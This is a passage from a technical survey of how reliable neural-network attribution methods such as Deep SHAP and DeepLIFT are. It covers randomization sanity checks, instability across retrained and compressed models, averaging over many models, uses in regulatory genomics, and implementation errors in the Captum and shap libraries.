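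Random weights can also occur by accident, for example when a programming error resets part of a network. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether attributions would reveal this defect and three others. The attribution methods tested included Kernel SHAP and expected gradients, but not DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP.

| Defect | How they created it | What the attributions showed |
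|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped 10% of the training labels | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much like those from a network trained with the correct label |
| Reset weights | Randomized VGG-16 from the output down | Several backward-pass methods did not respond to changes in the later layers |
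| Unfamiliar inputs | Showed pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Maps often looked normal, although the ranking of pixels had changed |

The background result is the most encouraging. The network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map based partly on the same method's map for the background alone. The similarity ranged from 0.78 for Kernel SHAP to 0.98. But the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, and in the later study with hospital tags, integrated gradients could highlight a tag even when the network did not rely on it.

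For the clothing pictures, the expected gradients maps from the right network and from one trained on digits had a structural similarity of 0.71 but a rank correlation of only 0.002. Someone looking at the maps could have thought that the two networks agreed, although their scores ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal-recognition software. More than 80% of them had experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predicted breeds and attribution maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend selling the network.

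Participants firmly rejected the network with a random top layer and the one trained on random labels, and declined to recommend a network shown breeds it had never learned. In all three cases, they mainly cited the wrong predictions as their reason and rarely cited the maps. The maps may still have contained useful information, because anyone who recognises a beagle can see that "pug" is wrong without using them. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on attributions in a task they know less about.

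The network trained with misleading backgrounds was a harder test because participants saw images with the same backgrounds as in training, so its predictions would have given them less reason for suspicion. Most said that the map did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the network. With integrated gradients, the method closest to DeepLIFT in the study, this network's average rating was 3.05, slightly above the normal network's 2.81, so the maps did not help participants prefer the normal network. With SmoothGrad, the misleading-background network averaged 1.98 and the normal network 3.77, so the choice of attribution method strongly affected the ratings.

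### Criticism of the randomization test

The task can make a method appear to fail the test. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so maps for trained and random networks may look alike even if the method depends on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image.

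In one task, Yona and Greenfeld placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for one with random weights, so it passed the weight-scrambling test, as plain gradients did. They conclude that guided backpropagation's failure on ordinary images may come from the task, and that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart.

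Their result is consistent with the finding that guided backpropagation ignores later layers. Training also changes the early layers, so a method that uses only those layers can still produce different results for a trained network and a completely random one. The cascade is a more specific test because its first steps change only the later layers.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to judging an attribution method by how much its attributions change when the weights are scrambled. Several of them had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which does badly on that test. When they blurred the highest-scoring parts of an image and measured how far the prediction fell, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than gradients and integrated gradients.

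One reason for the disagreement is the similarity measure. For two maps A and B, structural similarity includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If a map is random noise, its covariance with any other map is about zero, so the similarity is very low. A noisy method can therefore look more sensitive to the weights than a precise one. The choice of measure matters in newer work too. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, a 2025 paper on interpretable image networks, the maps before and after randomization were more alike by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

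The order of randomization also matters because the cascade leaves the early layers intact until the end. If those layers do not respond to a patch of plain grass, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay influential. If one unit's signal is ten times another's and both receive random weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the weaker signal makes the larger contribution only about 6% of the time. A faithful explanation should therefore keep some of its original pattern.

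Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals. Because the network's behaviour had only partly changed, an attribution that changed completely would have been wrong.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest ignoring inputs to which the early layers do not respond, and removing the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Neither change is easy to apply to every type of network. Randomizing from the input upward would avoid the problem of strong early signals. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports shuffling the weights in both directions and one layer at a time, and the method's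 attributions changed greatly in every case.

### What a pass leaves open

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the cascade as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. Many methods pass when the whole network is random. Every method compared in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) passed.

A method can even pass a weight-scrambling test without explaining anything. Suppose a program uses the network's weights to seed a random number generator and prints the resulting numbers as scores. Changing any weight would produce a completely different list, with about as little similarity to the original as possible.

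Deep SHAP does much better than that program, since its multipliers come from the network's own calculations. But an explanation can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them. In the experiment with generated patches, for example, Deep SHAP's explanation of an image with one patch barely changed with the class being explained.

The single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) shows that Deep SHAP's scores can respond to a change in weights and still be wrong. If the weight on x₂ changes from 1 to 3, the scores at (3, 2) go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1.67 and 3.33. They change greatly and reverse their order, which would pass the randomization test, but the Shapley values are now 1.5 and 3.5.

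## Studies of retrained, updated and compressed networks

Networks in everyday use go through milder changes than weight randomization. A hospital might retrain its network on a new year of records, or a company might compress one to run on a phone, with little change in accuracy. If the attribution scores change anyway, the network may now use its inputs differently, or the scores may have been unreliable from the start.

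### When the scores should stay the same

Suppose a network outputs x₁, and a second feature, x₂, equals x₁ in every record. A third feature, x₃, varies independently. For the record (2, 2, 1) and a reference of zeros, the output is 2 and the Shapley values are 2, 0 and 0. The table shows three possible replacements for this network.

| New network | Output | Shapley values | Where it agrees with the original |
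|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, computed by different internal steps | 2 | 2, 0, 0 | On every possible input |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | On every input that occurs |
| x₁/2 + x₃ | 2 | 1, 0, 1 | On some inputs, including this one |

A changed score is clearly an error only for the first network, because it computes the same function as the original. Deep SHAP can produce this error, as seen in the rewritten equivalent networks.

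The second network responds to x₂ and the original does not, although both give the same output on every real record. Marginal Shapley values, which Deep SHAP estimates, correctly change from 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ to 1 for each. Conditional Shapley values use only inputs that occur, so they would be the same for both networks, and someone who prefers that definition could call the change in the marginal values a fault. The third network now uses x₃, so a method that still gave x₁ all the credit would be wrong.

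These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Comparing predictions on a test set cannot distinguish the first network from the second, because they differ only on inputs outside the test set. Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence that two networks make the same predictions, since each can be right on about 90% of records while they disagree on as many as 20%. Someone can also deliberately alter a model so that its attribution scores mislead.

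### How correlated features divide the credit

Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated features are common and have nearly the same effect. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.98, like two measurements of the same tumour. The outcome is their average plus some noise, and the model is

f(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

The best weight is w = 0.5. Any other weight adds a squared error of

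(w − 0.5)² × 2(1 − 0.98) = 0.04 × (w − 0.5)²

For w = 0.6 or w = 0.4, the added error is 0.0004, which is tiny compared with the target's variance of about 1. For the input (2, 2), the model with w = 0.6 gives the features scores of 1.2 and 0.8, while the model with w = 0.4 gives them 0.8 and 1.2. Both sets of scores are exact, but they rank the features in opposite orders. If the features were uncorrelated, the same change in w would add 50 times as much error, so it would be easier to determine w from the data.

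The weights differ so little that small chance differences in training decide the ranking. These include the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the choice of records for the training set.

### A proof that one ranking cannot fit every model

*The Attribution Impossibility*, from May 2026, turns this problem into a theorem. It concerns a feature's overall importance, such as the average size of its SHAP score over many records, and defines three properties of a ranking:

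- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's score for the first is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every model, so it is unfaithful to the model that scores them in the opposite order.

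The proof is correct, and the paper includes a computer-checked version, but the result depends mostly on the assumption. Faithfulness here also means agreement with the scores rather than with the model's behaviour, so a ranking that reproduced every error in Deep SHAP's scores would count as faithful.

How often the theorem applies therefore depends on how often models disagree. The paper argues that disagreement is inevitable if two features play interchangeable roles in the data and training favors neither, because each must then rank higher half the time. Real features are seldom interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make their order unstable. In loan data from Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order stayed stable because age contributed about three times as much.

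The main experiment on real data used 50 XGBoost models, sets of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. The models classified breast tumours from 30 measurements, and TreeSHAP scored the importance of each measurement. Two measurements of the largest cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order by score differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 162 changed order in more than 10% of comparisons.

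Those 50 models split the data into training and test records differently, which accounts for part of the disagreement. When the researchers fixed both sets and changed only the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices, 102 pairs remained unstable. When they turned off all random sampling in XGBoost, every seed gave the same ranking. Training on different samples of 80% of the records then made 45 pairs unstable. Fixing the seed therefore makes a ranking repeatable on the same data, but retraining on next year's records can still reverse it.

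These results are for trees, whose attributions do not use DeepLIFT's rules. The closest evidence on neural networks comes from 20 small networks that the researchers trained on the same tumour data from different random starts and explained with Kernel SHAP. Of the 435 feature pairs, 380 were unstable, and perimeter and area reversed order in 40% of comparisons. Redrawing the background for a single network never reversed those two features, so the reversals came from differences between the networks. The experiment did not include Deep SHAP, which would probably show similar reversals because it estimates the same Shapley values.

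The researchers also trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least three of the 20 models reversed the order of the same correlated pair. A dataset with hundreds of pairs can easily meet this criterion, and the share that did was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the larger ones.

### Networks that differ only in their random choices

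In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, which switches off random units to prevent overfitting. For each source, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that source, and they trained another 100 with all three varying. They repeated this for five datasets and several training settings. They used networks with two hidden layers for the three tabular datasets and ResNet-20, a larger image network, for the two image datasets.

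The researchers compared explanations for pairs of networks that gave the same input the same label, counting the top-scoring features each pair shared. The explanations came from plain gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the change in output. On the tabular data, networks generally shared fewer top features when only their starting weights differed than when only the order of the examples or the dropout did. When everything varied, the results were similar to those for starting weights alone.

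The differences between the sources were smaller for images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement may be more likely when the top 10% of an image contains about 307 values, but chance would not raise the average overlap. Two random lists of the top 10% share 10% of their entries on average, however many features there are. Apicella and colleagues also note that they changed both the type of network and the type of data, so the cause is unclear.

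Their results also show that networks with nearly equal accuracy can make different predictions. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the accuracies within each pool had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point or less, but for up to half of the test images, at least two networks of nearly equal accuracy gave different labels. Such networks compute different functions, so it is reasonable for their explanations to differ.

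That study did not test Deep SHAP, but an earlier one, *Agree to Disagree* (2021), tested a version of SHAP. It trained networks of the same architecture on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, using different seeds, data orders and dropout. Both SHAP and integrated gradients gave different explanations for different training runs. Explanations for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, were very consistent across seeds and data orders. This contrast makes sense because training a support vector machine means solving a problem with a single best value, whereas training a deep network can reach many different solutions.

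### Do different scores mean different behaviour?

If two models give different scores because they work differently, an experiment on their inputs should reveal the difference. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (June 2026) tested this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, using models that predict California house prices and red wine quality. They trained 85 models of six kinds for each task and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. The candidates included neural networks, but none qualified. The models they kept were 16 boosting models for house prices and, for wine, 27 models based on boosting or on forests of decision trees.

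One check used pairs of models for which SHAP ranked different features first for the same input. Each of these two features was shifted by a fixed amount, and a pair passed if each model responded more strongly to its own top feature than the other model did. On the house data, 76% of the pairs failed, and on the wine data 66% did. If the scores were unrelated to the models' responses, each comparison would succeed about half the time and both would succeed about a quarter of the time, so about 75% of pairs would fail, which is close to the result for houses.

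Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method rather than the models. This may be too strong, because a SHAP score compares a feature's actual value with its values in the background, while the test measures the response to a small step from the actual value. In the earlier example of a model at its maximum, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², the feature's score of 2 is correct, but a small shift in the feature barely changes the output. The mismatch is worse for decision trees, because their output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold.

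The top SHAP feature also differed between models in only 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. When two models shared a top feature, shifting it moved both predictions in the same direction 99% of the time for houses and 86% for wine.

The same study also tested LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs for altered versions of an input. LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every model. The models may really have relied most on the same feature, or LIME's simple fit may have missed differences that SHAP detected. The tests do not show which explanation is correct.

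### Fine-tuned language models

Developers often take a language model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on their own task. The fine-tuned copies all start with nearly the same weights, which might make their explanations similar. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a model for each of several tasks, changing only the random seed. They kept only the copies with similar accuracy and the texts that all these copies labelled the same way, then explained the labels with layer-wise relevance propagation. They measured stability as the correlation between one copy's relevance scores and the average scores of the others.

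In the simplest task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the model had to identify which. The explanations were almost perfectly stable and attributed nearly all of the prediction to the name. Shuffling the words in each sentence made them slightly less stable. Stability fell more when the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For those sentences the correlation was around 0.7, although the copies could still learn the task perfectly.

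Layer-wise relevance propagation can credit only words that are present, so it has no obvious way to credit a missing word. Deep SHAP handles absence better in tabular data. In the attrition study, record 983 had no overtime, and Deep SHAP gave this an attribution of −0.94 because the background set contained people who did work overtime.

The choice of task affected the stability of explanations most. Explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts than for those that separated French news articles from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suggest that this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, which is plausible but unproven, since the texts also differed in length and language.

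*The Attribution Impossibility* reports a smaller experiment on DistilBERT, a compact language model. The researchers fine-tuned it five times on film reviews and scored each word by the attention it received from the rest of the model. For 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring words, including "not" and "bad", the five copies did not all score the same word higher. Training three times as long gave the same figure. Attention scores are not SHAP scores, and the paper treats the result as preliminary. When the researchers instead added random noise to the attention weights, 88% of the pairs became unstable, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning produces only a small part of the range of possible models.

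### A reliability index for successive checkpoints

During training, engineers save copies of a network called checkpoints. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, from February 2026, includes the most direct test of how Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT scores change between them. If Δ is the distance between the explanations that two checkpoints give for the same input, the paper defines their reliability as

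1 / (1 + Δ)

This index is 1 if the explanation does not change, and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The researchers calculated similar indices for noise in the input, duplicated features and the passage of time.

They report checkpoint drifts for three of their four datasets and omit the CIFAR-10 photographs because they do not consider drift in images directly comparable. They trained networks with two layers of 128 units on electrical recordings of the brain and on smartphone movement data. For electricity demand in Norway, they trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Deep SHAP used 100 background samples, while DeepLIFT and integrated gradients used an all-zero reference. The results are averages over ten random starts.

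| Method | Brain recordings | Smartphone movement | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 0.84 | −0.29 | 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Random scores | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MCIR, the researchers' own method | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These drift figures have problems that make it unsafe to conclude anything from them, although they make Deep SHAP look steadier than DeepLIFT on all three datasets. Deep SHAP could plausibly be steadier, because averaging over 100 references should smooth out some of the jumps that a single reference produces.

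Deep SHAP has a drift of −0.29 on the smartphone data, but a distance cannot be negative. The formula then gives a reliability of 1.41, above the maximum of 1. Perhaps the column contains a measure of similarity, such as a correlation, which can be negative. Larger numbers would then mean steadier explanations, and DeepLIFT would move from near the bottom of the list to near the top.

The random scores are just as puzzling, since they drift less than DeepLIFT on every dataset and less than Deep SHAP on two of the three. Random scores depend on neither the input nor the network, so redrawing them should produce the same typical drift in any test. However, the paper reports a drift of 7.07 for the brain recordings when noise is added to the input, but only 0.60 between checkpoints. For the smartphone data, the figures are 32.56 and 0.43. Either the two tests used different distance measures,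 or at least one of them did not redraw the random scores.

MCIR's perfect result is not evidence for the method because, according to a note to the table, its drift is zero by construction. The researchers observe that a list of scores that never changed would do equally well. Zero drift by construction also conflicts with the paper's description of MCIR as responding to the model, since a method that does so cannot guarantee zero drift for every change to the model.

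Even without these faults, the index would mix several causes of drift. It measures how close two checkpoints are by the distance between their weights, which is a poor guide to how differently the networks behave. Reordering the hidden units changes many weights by a large amount without changing any output, while a small change in one weight can make DeepLIFT's scores jump. In the earlier unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) at (10, 10), raising the weight on x₁ from 1 to 1.02 has the same effect as raising x₁ itself by 2%. The Rescale score of x₁ jumps from 0 to 5.1, while its exact Shapley value rises only from 4.95 to 5.1. Measuring how much of the drift in a trained network comes from the Rescale rule would require exact or well-sampled Shapley values for both checkpoints.

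### Pruned and quantized networks

Pruning removes weights or whole layers from a network to make it smaller, and quantization stores its numbers with less precision. Both are meant to preserve the network's predictions while reducing the memory and computation it needs. Recent studies have examined how compression affects explanations, though with explanation methods other than Deep SHAP.

*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (September 2026), a study of medical images, found that the effect of pruning on Grad-CAM maps depended on how the researchers chose which weights to remove. With 95% of the weights gone, the pruning method SNIP mostly kept the map centred on the lesion, and GraSP, another method, generally kept meaningful regions. Removing the smallest weights or random weights often produced implausible maps, and random removal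 sometimes left them almost blank.

The study traces some of this damage to vanishing gradients. After the smallest weights were removed, many units still responded to the image, but the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to weight those responses had almost disappeared. DeepLIFT replaces gradients with ratios of finite changes, so Deep SHAP might not fail in the same way. Also, a map centred on a lesion is plausible but not necessarily faithful, because a heavily pruned network may have stopped using the lesion.

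*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed attention layers from several language models, including Mistral 7B and Qwen-3 8B, and explained their predictions with LIME and Kernel SHAP. Removing one layer from Mistral barely changed LIME's top features for one set of science questions. As more layers were removed, deleting the highest-scoring words typically had less effect on the prediction. A second measure, which keeps only the highest-scoring words, gave less consistent results and moved in the opposite direction for Llama-3.

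This could mean that pruning can make explanations less faithful, as the study suggests, or that the pruned models respond less to the removal of any words, including the ones that matter to their predictions. Both measures are deletion tests, which cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and colleagues (2026) compared full-precision image classifiers with quantized versions, which store each number as an 8-bit integer. DenseNet161 had similar explanations at both levels of precision. EfficientNet-B0, a much smaller network, kept competitive accuracy and similar Grad-CAM maps after quantization, but its LIME scores became substantially worse.

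LIME randomly alters the input, so its scores vary somewhat even between two runs on the same network. That noise is unlikely to fully explain the finding, because the same procedure gave consistent results for DenseNet161. The finding means an engineer who checks a compressed network with only one attribution method may miss a change that another method would show.

### Averaging the scores over many models

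Because one model's ranking may be partly accidental, *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends DASH, a method that averages the size of each feature's SHAP scores over many independently trained models. When two features are interchangeable, their averages approach each other and DASH reports a tie instead of ranking one above the other. In the theorem's terms, it gives up completeness to gain stability.

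How many models this takes depends on the gap between two features. Let Δ now stand for the average difference between their scores, and σ for the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. To put the two in the wrong order no more than about 5% of the time, the paper's formula requires

M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. If σ is four times Δ, that means 44 models. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

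The paper's summary states that 25 models reduce reversals to below 1%. That held for simulated data, but not for the worst perimeter and worst area of the breast tumours:

| Models in each average | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the order reversed | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

Averages of ten models were no steadier than single models. The last column is necessarily zero because the researchers had only 50 models, so every average of 50 used all of them. A fair test would compare averages over separate groups of 50.

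A physics study applied the remedy to Deep SHAP itself. In *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability*, García-Velo, Puebla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise entanglement, a link between quantum particles, from measurement results. They ran DeepExplainer several times on each network, with new background samples each time, and averaged the scores. They then averaged the resulting rankings over independently trained networks.

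Importance rankings varied widely between individual networks. In two networks that the researchers picked for their contrast, one of the 15 informative measurements ranked third in the first and last in the second. To test the rankings, they trained new networks on fewer and fewer measurements, dropping the least important first. Averaging the rankings helped, since accuracy fell sharply when about four measurements remained with one network's ranking, but not until three remained with the averaged ranking.

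But theory identifies the important measurements better than either ranking. For the pure two-particle states in this test, three particular measurements on one of the particles are enough to detect entanglement. The averaged ranking had not put these three at the top, but when the researchers removed them last, accuracy fell sharply only once two measurements were left.

García-Velo and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on many measurements instead of isolating a minimal set. If so, DeepExplainer's ranking may be an accurate description of the networks, and the mistake would be to read it as a list of what the task requires. The corresponding three measurements on the other particle are also sufficient, so if some networks rely more on one particle and some on the other, the top measurements in the averaged ranking may be a mixture of the two sets that is not sufficient. Retraining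 on selected measurements also tests how much information they contain, not what the original networks used.

A more basic limitation is that the average may not describe any single model. Suppose half of a group of models use only x₁ and half use only x₂, and each gives its chosen feature a score of 1. Both features average 0.5, as they would in a group where every model used both equally and scored each 0.5. The standard deviation distinguishes the two groups because it is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. Apicella and colleagues therefore advise reporting any averaged attribution with either its spread or how often each feature ranks near the top.

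The spread still doesn't show which kind of model made a particular decision. In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, *The Attribution Impossibility* found that 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would get a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. The paper presents the averaged ranking, which is steadier, as a defensible explanation for regulators. But if one of the 25 models rejected an applicant mainly because of a low bonus, and the averaged ranking puts salary first, the lender would give a reproducible reason that does not describe its decision.

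The lender could avoid this mismatch by also averaging the models' outputs and basing its decisions on that average. The Shapley values of an averaged model are the averages of the separate models' Shapley values. The same holds for Deep SHAP if M networks run side by side and a final linear layer averages their outputs, because that layer multiplies each network's scores by 1/M. The scores must keep their signs when they are averaged. If a feature scores +1 in one of two networks and −1 in the other, it contributes nothing to the combined output, but averaging absolute values, as DASH does, would give it a score of 1.

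## How the scores have been used and misread in practice

Researchers have unusually good ways to check importance scores in regulatory genomics, the study of how DNA controls gene activity. They train networks to predict this activity from a DNA sequence, then use DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP to find the letters that contributed most to the prediction. They can compare the high-scoring letters with known motifs, or change the letters and see what happens.

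In 2026, *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* used the first kind of check, scoring each letter against 20 shuffled copies of the sequence. Software then picked out high-scoring 12-letter segments and searched for matches in a database of known motifs. The settings were fairly permissive, with a target false discovery rate of 20% for selecting segments and a P value cutoff of 0.01 for matching motifs. Such databases hold hundreds of motifs, and if the cutoff applies to each one separately, a random segment will match about one in every hundred by chance.

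A match also shows only that a segment looks like a binding site, and the network may not have used it. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for tangermeme, a software library that analyses DNA models, put GATAA, a weak version of the motif for the protein GATA2, into a random sequence and scored it with a network that predicts GATA2 binding. The scores highlighted the motif, but the highlight disappeared after the tutorial fixed a step of the calculation that the software had mishandled. The network had predicted hardly any binding pattern for this sequence. A database search would have matched the false highlight to a real GATA motif, and a biologist would probably have taken that as confirmation.

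### Mutating the sequence

Mutation is a better test because it changes the input. On a computer, researchers can replace each letter with each of the other three and record how the prediction changes. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* (2019) used DeepLIFT instead, partly to save computation, since mutating every letter takes three runs for each of 145 letters, or 435 per sequence.

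The other reason was redundancy. Sometimes either of two neighbouring motifs is enough to drive a gene. Mutating only one then barely changes the prediction, so both look unimportant. DeepLIFT can still credit both, as it did for the two inputs of the saturated network. To test such scores, a researcher would have to mutate both motifs at once.

Mutating a high-scoring motif in living cells tests the network and the scores together. If the mutation reduces the gene's activity, the network has probably learned some real biology and the scores probably identify it. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the scores may be wrong or they may accurately describe a network that relies on a pattern with no role in cells.

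### References, encoding and retraining

tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* calls the choice of reference sequence critical, but adds that suitable references are fairly easy to generate in genomics. Researchers have nevertheless made different choices. *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* used 100 shuffled sequences sampled from regulatory regions to explain CLIPNET, a model of where cells start copying DNA into RNA. *Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction* used 32 sequences without such a starting point, to ensure low activity.

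The choice of reference changes which difference in output the scores explain. Suppose a network only counts the Gs in a sequence. A shuffled copy of the sequence has the same number of Gs, so there is no difference in output to explain. If the reference is instead an inactive sequence with fewer Gs, its output is lower, and the extra Gs get credit for the difference.

The way networks encode DNA can also distort the scores. Each position enters the network as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the other three. These numbers always add up to 1, so adding 5 to a unit's four weights for that position and subtracting 5 from the unit's constant changes no prediction for real DNA. The table shows how this affects the scores when the letter is A.

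| Quantity | Original weights | Shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for A, C, G and T | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 5, 5, 5 |
| Gradient for A | 2 | 7 |
| Gradient for A minus the average of all four | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DeepLIFT score for replacing a reference G with A | 2 | 2 |

*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) addresses errors in gradient scores for networks of this kind. Subtracting the average of the four gradients removes the shift in this example. DeepLIFT avoids the shift when the reference is also real DNA and the score combines the multipliers of the new letter and the one it replaced. The multiplier for A alone would still include the shift, which the tangermeme library corrects for by default.

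Retraining also makes the scores vary. The CLIPNET researchers ran Deep SHAP on each separately trained copy of their model and averaged the scores. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that SHAP values from simple networks could vary greatly, and that adding many irrelevant features distorted the ranking of features that otherwise predicted the outcome well. In one comparison, a larger network gave steady predictions, but its attributions were little more consistent. The study's researchers suspect that networks exploit the irrelevant features during training. If so, at least some of the unstable scores may accurately describe networks that really did differ.

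*Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* chose integrated gradients over DeepLIFT because DeepLIFT does not guarantee implementation invariance, meaning its scores can depend on how a model is built.

### When the software changes the calculation

The false GATAA highlight came from a general weakness in how software implements DeepLIFT. The libraries apply DeepLIFT's rules only to a list of nonlinear operations and use the ordinary gradient for everything else. The gradient is correct for a weighted sum, but it gives the wrong multiplier for any nonlinear operation missing from the list.

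Captum's 2026 code has a rule for squaring a number but not for cubing one, so it uses the ordinary gradient for cubes. If an input x rises from 0 to 2, x³ rises by 8. The gradient at 2 is 12, so Captum gives x a score of 12 × 2 = 24. If the code computes the cube as x × x × x instead, Captum applies its rule for products and gives the correct score of 8.

In the GATA2 example, the network gave 1,000 outputs, one for each position in a DNA sequence. A custom layer weighted each output by its softmax probability so that the software could add them up and explain a single number. Neither tangermeme nor Captum had a rule for this layer. With the full-strength motif, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by 0.66 to 1.40, depending on the reference. Registering the layer as nonlinear reduced the gap to less than 0.000001. Tangermeme had warned about the problem, but Captum returned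 the same faulty scores without a warning. The tutorial concludes that such silent failures have almost certainly led people to calculate wrong attributions.

Captum has since added rules for products and softmax when programmers write them as plain functions, so this example may now work. Operations without a rule still get the ordinary gradient, with no warning. Captum also cannot reach the nonlinear steps inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, so it recommends building a custom version.

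Reusing a layer causes a different problem. Programmers often define one ReLU and call it at several points in a network. This doesn't affect the predictions, but Captum's FAQ warns against it for DeepLIFT. Captum stores one input and one output for each layer object, so a second call overwrites the values from the first. Suppose the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 in the first call and from 1 to 3 in the second. The correct multipliers are 0.5 and 1, but the stored values would give only 1. The current code detects the missing record and stops with an error.

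The shap library has had similar gaps. In *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a forum user reported warnings about two unrecognized layers, Flatten and AdaptiveMaxPool2d. Flatten only rearranges numbers, so the ordinary gradient handles it correctly, but AdaptiveMaxPool2d selects maxima and needs its own rule. The two warnings looked the same, so a user would need to know what each layer did to tell which warning meant the scores could be wrong. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library added support for Flatten in PyTorch only in October 2025.

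Another user, in *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch*, could not run DeepExplainer on a standard ResNet-50 because one of the network's operations overwrote its own input. Earlier versions had given a warning, but now the program stopped, which is inconvenient but safer than returning wrong scores that look plausible.

### What the additivity check can catch

The most useful protection against these faults is to check that the scores add up to the change in output. This check would catch the x³ error, because the score is 24 but the output changes by only 8. It can miss the same error when two mistakes cancel.

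| Function and input, with a reference of zero | Scores | Total of the scores | Change in output | Correct Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ at 2, without a rule for cubes | 24 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| x₁³ − x₂³ at (2, 2), without a rule for cubes | 24, −24 | 0 | 0 | 8, −8 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) at (3, 2), with the Rescale rule | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Only the first row fails the check. The second row passes even though both scores are three times too large. The third row shows the Rescale rule's own error, which always passes because the rule preserves the total. Passing the check is therefore little evidence that any single score is correct.

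According to SHAP's documentation, DeepExplainer's scores should add up to the output minus the average output over the background set. A check of this total can miss errors that cancel across references. Captum offers a stricter check because it can report the gap between the summed scores and the output difference for each reference separately.

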